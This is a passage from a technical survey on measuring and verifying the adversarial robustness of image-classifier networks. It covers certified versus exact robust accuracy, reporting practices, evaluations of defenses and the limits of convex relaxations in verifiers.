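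Unanswered queries were more common than this, but most had no effect on the recorded distance, because a timeout matters only if no query at another radius settles the answer. The bias on these 12 networks must therefore be small, though Bosman and colleagues report more unanswered queries and looser bounds on their more complex networks.

Researchers can avoid choosing between these treatments by keeping both ends of every interval. An image with interval L to U is robust at every radius up to L, broken at every radius from U upwards, and undecided in between. In the example, robust accuracy is between 20% and 40% at radius 0.08. At radius 0.05 it is exactly 60%, although two of the five distances are unknown.

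Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with times until an event, has methods for estimating a distribution from interval-censored data. The usual methods assume that how an interval arose gives no further information about where the value lies within it. That assumption is doubtful here because queries tend to get harder near the minimal distortion, so a timeout at one radius is weak evidence that the minimal distortion is close to that radius. The lower and upper curves of robust accuracy don't depend on this assumption.

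### What "certified accuracy" counts

Papers on certified training usually report certified accuracy, which Melis and colleagues define as the share of the validation set that a verifier proves robust. This is r/N, the lower end of the interval. Their procedure for each image is typical of how researchers obtain the number:

1. Check the network's answer on the original image. A misclassified image counts as uncertified.
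2. Run AutoAttack. If it finds an adversarial example, the image counts as uncertified.
3. Try interval arithmetic, followed by two incomplete verifiers that use tighter linear bounds.
4. If all of these fail, run α,β-CROWN's branch and bound for up to 400 seconds, with an overall limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

An image counts as uncertified if the verifier times out on it, just as it does if it has a known adversarial example. Melis and colleagues also report accuracy under AutoAttack, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. This bound may be higher than necessary, because α,β-CROWN can find adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. Among the images that withstand AutoAttack but are not certified, the two percentages don't show how many timed out and how many had an adversarial example that the verifier found.

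Certified accuracy can rise even when a network does not become more robust. Tjeng and colleagues took the SDP-trained network and set its smallest weights to zero, which made it easier to verify:

| Hidden-layer weights set to zero | Ordinary error | Proved robust | Broken | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.18% | 69.19% | 14.36% | 16.45% |
| 50% | 4.22% | 74.75% | 14.60% | 10.65% |
| 80% | 4.22% | 81.74% | 15.03% | 3.23% |
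| 90% | 4.93% | 81.24% | 17.97% | 0.79% |

(All but the first also had a quarter of their output-layer weights set to zero.)

With 80% of the weights removed, certified accuracy was 12.6 percentage points higher than the original network's. The share of images with a known adversarial example also rose slightly. The true robust accuracy may have gone up or down, but reporting only certified accuracy would make the change look like a large improvement.

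Time limits in seconds also make the result depend on hardware. Melis and colleagues report two certified accuracies, 65.08% and 65.20%, for their method, AD-CERT, on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. The ordinary accuracy is 79.21% in both cases, which suggests that they verified the same network twice. They used several kinds of graphics processor and sometimes switched to faster ones for this dataset and radius, which may explain the difference.

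Comparisons between papers are also affected by differences in training. Melis and colleagues took most of their comparison figures from CTBench, a shared library and benchmark for certified training, because its results are generally higher than those in the original papers. For CC-DIST, they quote a published certified accuracy of 64.60% at radius 2/255, but they got 59.80% when they trained it themselves. They suggest that a different teacher and less tuning could explain part of this 4.80-point gap, which is ten times the 0.48 points by which AD-CERT beats the published figure.

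The annual neural network verification competition assesses verification tools on selected networks, according to Bosman and colleagues. A tool can settle a query by proving robustness or by finding an adversarial example, so the share of queries it settles is not a network's robust accuracy.

### Sampling error

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty from undecided images when a result is meant to apply to new images. If the test images are a random sample, the usual 95% margin for a share p measured on N images is about

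±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

| Number of images | Margin at 50% robust accuracy | Margin at 90% robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 200 | ±6.9 points | ±4.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.9 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | ±0.6 points |

Testing more images reduces sampling error but leaves the undecided share about the same. A longer time limit reduces that share but not the sampling error. If a verifier leaves 1% of 200 images undecided, extra computing time is better used to test more images, but more images would hardly help if it leaves 16% of 10,000 undecided.

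A cautious range for new images runs from the lower end of the interval minus the margin of error to the upper end plus that margin. With the usual 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the interval that Melis and colleagues found for AD-CERT at radius 2/255 widens from 65.08%–68.39% to about 64.1%–69.3%.

Many reported improvements are smaller than this. On MNIST, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is above the previous best by 0.01 points at radius 0.1 and by 0.03 points at radius 0.3, which is one and three images out of 10,000, respectively. Its gains on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are between 0.31 and 0.48 points.

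When researchers test two networks on the same images, they can measure the difference in robust accuracy more precisely than these margins suggest. Images on which both networks are robust, or both broken, don't affect the difference. Suppose two networks with robust accuracies near 36% are tested on 10,000 images. The first is robust on 270 images where the second is not, and the second is robust on 230 where the first is not. The difference is 0.40 points, with a margin of about ±0.44. Treating the two results as independent would give a margin of ±1.3. Calculating the smaller margin requires both networks' outcomes on every image, not just the two published percentages.

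Retraining the same network also changes the result. Melis and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 with three methods, using three random seeds for each. Certified accuracy was 35.78 ± 0.15% for AD-CERT, 34.68 ± 0.32% for CC-DIST and 35.05 ± 0.90% for MTL-IBP, an older method. A half-point lead from a single training run could easily be due to the seed.

### When two intervals overlap

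Network A is certain to be more robust than network B on a test set only if A's certified accuracy (the lower end of its interval) exceeds B's accuracy under attack (the upper end of B's interval). If the intervals overlap, either network could be more robust, depending on the undecided images.

Tjeng and colleagues tested two MNIST networks with the same architecture at radius 0.1. The network with certified training has a robust error of exactly 4.38%, while the adversarially trained network's error is between 4.21% and 7.21%. PGD had found almost the same error for both, but the adversarially trained network could be better by up to 0.17 points or worse by up to 2.83 points.

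Unlike a confidence interval, an interval caused by timeouts gives no information about which values inside it are more likely. Two confidence intervals can overlap slightly even when there is good statistical evidence of a difference, because values near their ends are less plausible.

Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, using four teachers. They trained the teachers for 240 epochs (long) or 30 epochs (short), with PGD or a variant called EDAC. Each range below runs from certified accuracy to accuracy under AutoAttack.

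| Teacher | AD-CERT | CC-DIST | More robust on these images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, long | 35.21% to 35.95% | 33.75% to 34.80% | AD-CERT, by at least 0.41 points |
| PGD, short | 35.61% to 36.52% | 34.81% to 36.05% | Unknown |
| EDAC, long | 35.60% to 36.46% | 34.55% to 35.69% | Unknown |
| EDAC, short | 35.84% to 36.69% | 34.68% to 35.76% | AD-CERT, by at least 0.08 points |

AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy than CC-DIST with all four teachers, but it is provably more robust with only two. With the long EDAC teacher, the intervals overlap by 0.09 points. CC-DIST could be more robust there only if nearly all of AD-CERT's unsettled images were breakable and nearly all of CC-DIST's were robust. That seems unlikely, but the intervals don't rule it out.

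On TinyImageNet, the comparison is much less certain. AD-CERT's interval (27.68% to 30.68%) lies inside CC-DIST's (23.57% to 32.66%), so AD-CERT could be anywhere from 7.1 points more robust than CC-DIST to 5.0 points less robust.

### A reporting template

A useful report lists the three outcomes separately and gives the conditions under which the verifier stopped. The template below uses the SDP-trained network of Tjeng and colleagues as an example.

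| Item | SDP-trained network |
|---|---|
| Test images | All 10,000 in the MNIST test set |
| Norm and radius | ℓ∞, 0.1 |
| Misclassified without perturbation | 418 |
| Also broken by PGD | 733 |
| Broken only by the verifier | 285 |
| Proved robust | 7,291 (6,919 by MIPVerify, 372 only by the incomplete verifier) |
| Undecided | 1,273 |
| Robust accuracy on these images | 72.91% to 85.64% |
| Range with sampling error | 72.0% to 86.3% |
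| Verifier, solver and limit | MIPVerify, Gurobi 7.5.2, 1,200 s per image |
| Hardware | 8 virtual processors at 2.2 GHz, 8 GB of memory |

Crashes and memory errors should be counted separately from timeouts, because a longer time limit may not fix them. If the researchers trained the networks themselves, the report should also give the number of training runs and the results of each.

A study of distances needs both ends of the interval for every image, including those whose search did not finish. It can then report the mean of the lower ends and the mean of the upper ends, and the exact mean lies between them. It should also state whether misclassified images count as zero or are left out, as Bosman and colleagues do, because leaving them out raises the mean.

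When researchers publish the outcome for each image, along with the adversarial examples, others can run a newer verifier on only the undecided images and add its results to the existing ones. They can also compare two networks image by image and check the adversarial examples.

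## Defenses tested with exact verifiers

An exact test of a defense compares the minimal distortions of the same images on two networks with the same architecture, one with the defense and one without. Distances found by an attack can't replace the exact ones, because they also grow when a defense only makes adversarial examples harder to find.

### Robustness and failed attacks

Take a one-input network with the original image at x = 0 and a margin of 1 − 2x, so that the nearest error is at 0.5. Two defenses change the margin in different ways:

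| Network | Margin | Distance found by gradient descent from 0 | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 1 − 2x | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Defense A | 1 − x | 1 | 1 |
| Defense B | 1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.4) | none found | 0.5 |

Defense A doubles the distance to the nearest error. Defense B leaves that distance unchanged but flattens the margin around the image, so an attack that uses gradient descent has no slope to follow. B looks like the better defense when the two are judged only by that attack.

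Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the effect of Defense B "obscurity". They define it as the true risk minus the risk that an attack measures, which for a share of misclassified images is the attack gap. Accuracy under attack equals robust accuracy plus the attack gap, so

change in accuracy under attack = change in robust accuracy + change in attack gap

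An attack alone shows only how much a defense changes accuracy under that attack. On a network small enough to verify, a complete verifier gives the change in robust accuracy. Subtracting this from the change in accuracy under attack gives the change in the attack gap.

### Adversarial training on 35 matched cases

Carlini and colleagues believed they were the first to prove that a defense not designed with proofs in mind increased robustness. They used the same two MNIST networks of 72 hidden units as when they tested the Carlini-Wagner attack, one trained normally and one with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. Reluplex finished 35 of the 90 ℓ∞ cases on both networks.

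| Network | Attack's average distance | Exact average distance | Mean gap per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 0.042 | 0.039 | 12.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.18 | 0.165 | 11.2% |

The exact average rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The paper describes this as an improvement "by an average of 423%", but the increase is 323%, because 0.165 is 423% of 0.039. The factor compares two averages, so it may not be typical of individual cases.

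The attack alone would have given a factor of 4.3, close to the one the verifier proved. The gap between the attack's result and the verifier's in each case stayed about the same after adversarial training, though it would have grown if the training had mainly hidden adversarial examples from the attack. Carlini and colleagues took the stable gap as a sign that the network had not merely learned to resist the attack used in training.

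In 7 of the 35 cases, the exact distance shrank, by 12.8% on average. Each distance is measured to one particular wrong class, so the nearest adversarial example of any class may still have moved further away. But a defense that helps on average can still make a network easier to fool into choosing a particular wrong class for a particular image.

The 35 cases come from at most 10 images and one pair of networks, and they exclude every case where Reluplex ran out of time on either network. Across all 90 cases, using the closest adversarial example found whenever Reluplex ran out of time, the average distances are 0.061 for the normally trained network and 0.203 for the other, a factor of 3.3. In the 55 excluded cases, the factor is only about 3.0. The true factor there is probably somewhat higher, because 52 of the 55 distances for the normally trained network are upper bounds, compared with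 9 for the other. The gain is still large, but three to four times is a safer summary than 4.2.

Counts over whole test sets also support adversarial training. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at radius 2/255, robust accuracy was at least 44% on each of the three adversarially trained networks and at most 20.8% on the normally trained one. Researchers could run a much larger matched comparison with the UG100 dataset, because Marro and Lombardi trained six architectures both normally and adversarially.

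### Binarized networks

For another kind of network, the binarized neural network, testing with an attack greatly overestimated the robustness gained from adversarial training. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, trained networks whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose hidden units output only 0 or 1. Each hidden unit therefore tests a counting condition, such as "at least three of these five inputs are on". Their verifier passes these conditions to a solver for logical formulas, which can often determine a unit's output before all its inputs are known. Once three of the five inputs are on, for example, the other two no longer matter. In their main tests, the verifier reached a definite result for every image within the time limit.

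The difficulty lies in the gradients. A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so both training and PGD need a substitute slope. The usual substitute is 1 when the unit's input r is between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. It cuts off the gradient completely for any unit outside that range. Jia and Rinard used this smooth alternative:

1 − tanh²(αr)

At r = 2, the usual substitute gives 0, while the smooth one gives 0.07 for α = 1 and 0.42 for α = 0.5. The "adaptive" version of the training resets α at the start of each epoch to the value that makes PGD succeed most often. A further version also uses the verifier during the last ten epochs to find adversarial examples for images that PGD failed to break, and trains on those examples.

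The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. The attack gap is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Slope used in training and in PGD | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Attack gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual substitute | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% | 11.66 points |
| Smooth, α = 1 | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% | 10.28 points |
| Smooth, adaptive α | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% | 4.61 points |
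| Adaptive α and verifier's examples | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% | 3.86 points |

With the usual substitute, accuracy under PGD was about twice the true robust accuracy. Choosing between the two training methods by accuracy under PGD would also have favored the less robust network. Moving from a fixed α to an adaptive one raised robust accuracy by 5.38 points but lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.29 points, so the attack gap between them shrank by 5.67 points.

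The PGD attack uses the same slope as the training, so it differs from row to row. Part of the narrowing therefore comes from a better attack, but the values in the exact column don't depend on the attack.

Jia and Rinard also tested a defense that combines two of these networks and rejects an image when they disagree. An attacker then succeeds only by making both networks give the same wrong answer. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the attacker could succeed on 17.21% of images, compared with 33.58% and 22.41% against the two networks separately. Accuracy on unaltered images was 93.32%, lower than for either network alone.

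This result depends on counting a rejection as a success for the defender. The pair answers correctly under every perturbation only if both networks do, so its robust accuracy, in the sense used for a single network, can't exceed that of the weaker network. The networks have robust accuracies of 66.42% and 77.59%, which puts the pair's between 44.01% and 66.42%. The second network therefore helps someone who mainly fears wrong answers, but not someone who wants the system to keep working under attack.

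### Overstated robustness on ReLU networks

PGD also overstated the robustness of some ordinary ReLU networks. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) trained networks to be both robust and easy to verify by encouraging sparse weights and stable ReLUs. Jia and Rinard compared those results with their own for binarized networks with the same small convolutional architecture. The ranges allow for images on which the verifier ran out of time.

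| Dataset and radius | ReLU network, under PGD | ReLU network, exact | Binarized network, under PGD | Binarized network, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.13% | 94.33% to 94.38% | 93.47% | 89.29% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.05% | 80.68% to 81.70% | 80.70% | 66.42% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.92% | 45.93% to 47.79% | 33.70% | 26.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 26.78% | 20.27% to 22.74% | 24.60% | 18.93% |

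On the ReLU network for MNIST at radius 0.3, PGD overstated robust accuracy by more than 10 points. This is a serious error, but the network is still very robust, because exact verification showed that it withstands every allowed perturbation on four images in five. In both papers, the researchers verified their own networks.

For most published defenses, no exact value exists, and only a stronger attack can show that an earlier estimate was too high. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, reran PGD on well-known networks with better settings. They also tried a version that aims at each wrong class in turn. Ordinary PGD follows whichever wrong class is scoring highest at the moment, which can lead it away from the one class that the attacker could actually reach. Combining their attacks gave these results:

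- Accuracy on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network at radius 0.3 fell from 89.62% to 88.18%.
- Their CIFAR-10 network fell from 45.21% to 44.03% at radius 8/255.
- A CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a later variant of adversarial training, fell from 56.53% to 53.05% at radius 0.031.

These corrections are small, and none of them shows how much of the attack gap remains. In another case, the stronger attack removed a defense's apparent advantage. On ImageNet, a network with extra layers for filtering out noise looked more robust than a standard one under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal when the attack aimed at each class in turn. (The defense's designers had measured robustness to attacks aimed at a random class, so their own results may still stand.)

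### From a small network to a large one

Most users care about a proof on a small network only if it is evidence about larger ones. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defense that doesn't work on a large dataset probably won't work on a small one either, so a small exact trial would expose it. They give no experimental evidence for this. If they are right, passing the small trial is a good sign for larger networks, but a defense that fails on a small network might still work on a large one.

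How much either result reveals depends on how often good defenses pass the small trial. Suppose half of all defenses work at full size, and that those that don't work pass the small trial 20% of the time:

| Share of good defenses that pass the small trial | Chance that a defense works at full size if it passes | Chance that it works at full size if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 11% |
| 50% | 71% | 38% |

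The second row covers the case where good defenses often need a large network. In that case, passing the test is still informative, but failing it is a weak reason to abandon a defense.

Adversarial training may depend on network size. Mądry and colleagues' case for it applies to networks large enough to fit the adversarial examples as well as the original images. In the trial with 72 hidden units, even a tiny network gained a lot from it on MNIST, so a lack of capacity did not make the defense wrongly appear to fail there. It still could on a harder task.

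Jia and Rinard trained binarized networks of two sizes, so their exact counts allow a rough check of whether size helps. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the larger network had a robust accuracy of 77.59% and the smaller one 66.42%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the figures were 22.55% and 18.93%. Part of this difference comes from the verifier's adversarial examples, which they added when training the larger networks. Without them, the larger CIFAR-10 network reached 20.08%, 1.15 points above the smaller one. Size seems to help, but these figures can't cleanly separate its effect from that of other changes in training.

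More capacity doesn't always help either. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, a 2018 study of certified training, includes adversarially trained networks of three sizes for comparison. The largest, with 230,000 hidden units, did worse under PGD than the medium one, with 47,000, probably because it had overfitted.

A small trial can also make a defense look better than it is, because attacks can be more reliable on small networks than on larger ones. Gowal and colleagues compared the gradients of adversarially trained MNIST networks at random points around test images. These gradients would all be the same in a linear network, and the smallest network came closest to this. The attack that targets each class in turn also worked better on it than on the larger networks. The close match between attack and exact distances on a network with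 72 hidden units may therefore not hold for a larger MNIST network. But size alone doesn't determine how linear a network is, since the much larger CIFAR-10 networks in the same study also behaved almost linearly near test images.

For adversarial training, the small exact trial and the attacks on large networks give consistent results. Uesato and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network that kept 47% accuracy under PGD at radius 8/255 and attacked it without relying on its gradients. For only 0.2% of the images, their attack succeeded where PGD had failed. Each result makes it less likely that the other is misleading, though neither proves that the large network is robust.

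### Defenses broken by attacks

Most refutations of defenses have come from attackers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose defenses. Uesato and colleagues give several examples. The perturbation radii are on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

| Defense | Dataset and radius | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
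|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which moves an image towards what a generative model considers likely | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | below 10% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | 0% |
| Random padding and resizing | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | below 1% |
| A network that removes adversarial noise | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | 0% |

Many of the original evaluations tested the defended network on adversarial examples created for the undefended one. Such tests give little evidence of robustness to an attacker who targets the defended system directly. To attack the noise-removing network, Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the noise remover and the classifier together. To attack random resizing, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

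PixelDefend and JPEG compression have no useful gradient, so the attack estimates one from outputs alone. It adds a small random pattern of increases and decreases to all pixels at once, subtracts the same pattern from the original image, and compares the two margins. The difference shows whether the pattern points towards an error, and averaging over thousands of patterns gives a direction to follow. Each step needs thousands of runs of the whole system, so PixelDefend was tested on only 100 images.

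A published robust accuracy can sometimes be ruled out without a new attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (a 2020 collection of attacks) treats one defense's reported accuracy of nearly 40% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 as a clear sign of a failing attack. Every ball of that radius contains the same grey image, so the figure can't be the true robust accuracy unless a single class makes up nearly 40% of the test set.

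Unreliable evaluations of defenses have persisted. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that two existing tests would have given strong evidence that the defense's original evaluation was unreliable. One is simply to plot the loss around an image. The plot was full of spikes, which trap gradient descent in local minima.

Exact verifiers confirmed that adversarial training works on small networks. They also lowered the attack-based robustness estimates for several other defenses, in one case by half. None of these exact tests showed a published defense to be as weak as an undefended network, and attacks produced every result in which robust accuracy fell to nearly zero.

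This doesn't mean defenses are generally sound. Researchers rarely need a verifier to refute a defense because they can attack the original, full-size system. The defenses most likely to disrupt gradients are also often the hardest to verify.

### Defenses outside a verifier's reach

Tjeng and colleagues' verifier requires every layer to be piecewise linear, as ReLUs, convolutions and max-pooling are. Some preprocessing steps meet this condition. For example, a noise-removing network built only from ReLUs and linear layers could be verified together with the classifier as one deeper network. PixelDefend does not meet the condition, because it runs an optimisation on every image using a generative model with smooth, curved functions. A verifier would have to encode each step of that optimisation and approximate the curved functions, so its result would no longer be exact.

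Rounding is a less clear-cut case. It destroys gradients because it is a staircase function, which is flat between steps. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that a staircase function misleads even CLEVER, a method meant to estimate a lower bound on minimal distortion without running an attack. But a verifier can consider each step separately. Jia and Rinard's networks round every pixel before the first layer, usually in steps of 2ε. A pixel can then normally take only two values within the ball, which makes the search easier. JPEG compression also rounds, but it first mixes the pixels in each block. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a verifier could need up to about 150,000 integer variables for the compression alone.

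With a randomised defense, the same image may fool the network on some runs and not others, so researchers must first decide how often it has to do so to count as an adversarial example. If an image fools the network on 30% of runs, an attacker who can try it ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

Fixing the random choices in advance turns the defense into an ordinary network, but a verifier must then search for one image that fools many copies of it. The original evaluation of the random-resizing defense used 21 fixed patterns. With that many patterns, the small convolutional network of Tjeng and colleagues would go from 4,804 ReLUs to 100,884. The result would hold only for those patterns, and the real defense uses others too.

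Complete verifiers search too slowly to be practical for very large networks. The 2018 study of certified training included a network with 1.8 million hidden units, trained on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. At radius 1/255, the adversarially trained version was 29.97% accurate under PGD but had no useful guarantee. The version with certified training was only 9.12% accurate under PGD, and interval arithmetic proved it robust on 6.13% of images. A complete verifier was too slow even for this second version, so the true robust accuracy of the first could be anywhere from zero to 29.97%.

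## Certificates from faster methods compared with exact answers

When an incomplete verifier fails to certify an image, the image may have an adversarial example within the radius, or the verifier's bound may be too loose to prove that the image is robust. If the network is small enough for a complete verifier, researchers can tell which is true and measure how much robustness the faster method fails to certify.

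### The certificate gap

Let c(x) be the largest radius at which an incomplete verifier certifies the image x. The certificate gap for that image is

ρ(x) − c(x)

For a test set, let C(ε) be the share of images with c(x) > ε. The certificate gap at radius ε is

R(ε) − C(ε)

which is the share of images that are robust but uncertified. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, call these images false negatives. Many papers report an upper bound on robust error instead of a certified share. Subtracting the exact robust error from that bound gives the same gap.

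A large gap between certified distance and minimal distortion can produce a large gap between certified and robust accuracy, or none at all, depending on the radius. Suppose a verifier certifies a radius of exactly half the minimal distortion for every image, so that certified accuracy C(ε) equals robust accuracy R(2ε), and that five images have minimal distortions of 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.15. At radius 0.005, four images are robust and the verifier certifies all of them. At radius 0.04, three are robust and it certifies only one, a gap of 40 percentage points.

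### How the bounds lose precision

A small example shows what each type of relaxation leaves out. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1 and feed two ReLUs:

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The largest possible value of y₁ + y₂ is 2. If both ReLUs are on, the sum is 2x₁, and if only one is on, it is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂. None of these exceeds 2.

Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4. Each ReLU can output 2 on its own, but the first needs x₂ = 1 and the second needs x₂ = −1.

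**The triangle relaxation** gives an upper bound of 3. It limits y₁ to (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and y₂ to (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which sum to x₁ + 2. The linear program uses the same x₂ for both ReLUs, so it avoids the contradiction in the interval bound. But at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, it lets each ReLU output 1.5, although the true output of each is 1.

**Semidefinite programming** gives a bound of 1 + √2, or about 2.41, with the constraints that Maleki and colleagues list. It describes a ReLU with input z and output y by the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The last condition contains products of variables, so the program treats every product, such as x₁y₁ or y₁y₂, as a separate unknown and arranges them in a matrix. If these unknowns were true products, the matrix would have rank one. The relaxation requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues, which makes the problem convex. The bound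 is tighter here because the matrix links the two ReLUs to each other.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a linear relaxation can also be tighter than a semidefinite one, for instance when a layer has only one unit. For a single ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to 10, the linear triangle relaxation allows an output of up to 0.91 when the input is zero, while the semidefinite relaxation allows up to 1.58.

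These errors grow with depth. Suppose every layer replaces a pair of values (a, b) with (a + b, a − b), and biases keep all the ReLUs on. Apart from a constant shift, two such layers turn (a, b) into (2a, 2b), so the true range of each value doubles every two layers. The ranges computed by interval arithmetic double at every layer, because it treats the two values as independent even though both depend on the same a and b. After ten layers, the computed ranges are 32 times as wide as the true ones.

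Linear bounds are exact in that example because every ReLU is stable. In a real network, the triangle adds some slack at each unstable ReLU. Salman and colleagues note that this slack also widens the bounds l and u on the inputs of later layers. Wider bounds make the triangles larger and can force the verifier to treat a stable ReLU as unstable.

### Exact values against earlier certificates

Tjeng and colleagues compared the targeted distances certified by four incomplete verifiers with the exact ones for 100 MNIST images. The networks were normally trained and had only two or three hidden layers of 20 units. In the ℓ∞ norm, even the best verifier certified less than half the exact distance on average. The gap was also large in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, and it was larger on the deeper network.

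They compared their exact counts for whole test sets with the best upper bounds that others had published or could compute with earlier methods. The last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Network | Radius | Earlier bound on robust error | Exact robust error | Certificate gap | Share of robust images left uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 15.41% | 9.74% | 5.67 points | 6% |
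| Convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 5.82% | 4.38% | 1.44 points | 2% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.2 | 17.50% | 10.68% | 6.82 points | 8% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 35.03% | 25.79% | 9.24 points | 12% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.4 | 62.49% | 48.98% | 13.51 points | 26% |

At radius 0.1, the gap is about four times as large for the adversarially trained network as for the one trained to do well on its own certificate. The two networks also differ in architecture, and the bounds come from different verifiers, so training may not explain all of the difference.

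The gap grows with the radius in the four convolutional rows, even though each network was trained for the radius in its row. The average number of unstable ReLUs, out of 4,804, rose only from 121 at radius 0.1 to 173 at radius 0.4, so larger triangles at the unstable ReLUs probably account for much of the growth in the gap.

The gap between the bound and the exact error can be larger or smaller on a bigger network. On a convolutional network with ten times as many units and twice as many convolutional layers, the earlier bound at radius 0.3 was 41.98% and the exact error is about 24.2%. The gap is almost 18 points, about twice the smaller network's gap at that radius. But on a CIFAR-10 residual network with 107,496 units, the bound at radius 8/255 was 78.52%, and Zhang and colleagues later counted an exact error of 77.56% or 77.57%, a gap of less than one point.

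### The convex relaxation barrier

Many incomplete verifiers trade tightness for speed even within linear relaxation. The triangle bounds each ReLU from below with two lines, y = 0 and y = z. Verifiers such as Fast-Lin and CROWN use only one line below each ReLU and one above it, and work backwards through the layers as *Beta-CROWN* does. Their bounds are looser than the best bound the triangles allow. Salman and colleagues asked how much of the certificate gap would disappear if a verifier computed that best bound.

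Salman and colleagues first showed that a large family of verifiers cannot give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation, a limit they call the convex relaxation barrier. The family contains every verifier that relaxes the nonlinearity of one layer at a time, including interval arithmetic, Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepZ and DeepPoly. It also contains methods that solve the dual problem, in which any trial solution gives a valid bound. They proved that even the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem has the same best bound as the triangle relaxation. Semidefinite programs, branch and bound, and methods that limit how fast the network's output can change lie outside the family.

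Computing the best linear bound for one image took two linear programs for every hidden unit, one for each end of its range, and then one for each wrong class. The study solved about 100 million linear programs, using more than 22 years of processor time spread over 1,000 machines. It compared the results with those from a fast linear verifier, PGD, and MIPVerify with a one-hour limit. The table shows some of the results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. "Certified" means training for the fast linear bound.

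| Training | Radius | Exact robust error | Best linear bound | Fast linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the adversarially trained network at radius 0.1, the best linear bound improved on the fast one by about 10 points but still left a certificate gap of at least 27 points, and possibly 45. A better algorithm for the same relaxation can't close that gap. On the certified network at radius 0.3, the best bound reduced the 7-point gap to 0.3 points, so nearly all of the loss there came from the fast verifier's shortcuts rather than the triangle relaxation.

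Salman and colleagues also bounded minimal distortions for ten images from each dataset. They had no exact distances and compared the certified distances with those found by PGD, so their gaps include any error in the attack. On normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the PGD distance was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. The table gives the median gap, as a percentage of the PGD distance, for their fully connected networks of different depths with 100 units per layer, using the best linear bound.

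| Training | 2 hidden layers | 9 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 46% | 57% |
| Adversarial | 33% | 64% |
| Certified | 21% | 26% |

Greater width had a similar effect. Making a convolutional network eight times as wide raised the median gap from 53% to 69% with normal training and from 38% to 56% with adversarial training. These percentages come from only ten images, so the exact values are unreliable, but the increases are consistent with what Tjeng and colleagues found on their two small networks.

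### Methods that pass the barrier

In the example with two ReLUs, the triangle relaxation gave an upper bound of 3 when the true maximum was 2. Two extra inequalities are enough to fix this:

y₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂

Both inequalities are valid for all allowed inputs. The first holds because x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least −1. Adding the two inequalities gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, which is exact. The triangle does not include these inequalities because it is built from only the range of the sum x₁ + x₂, while they also use the separate ranges of x₁ and x₂. Tjeng and colleagues mention that their mixed-integer program could include extra constraints like these.

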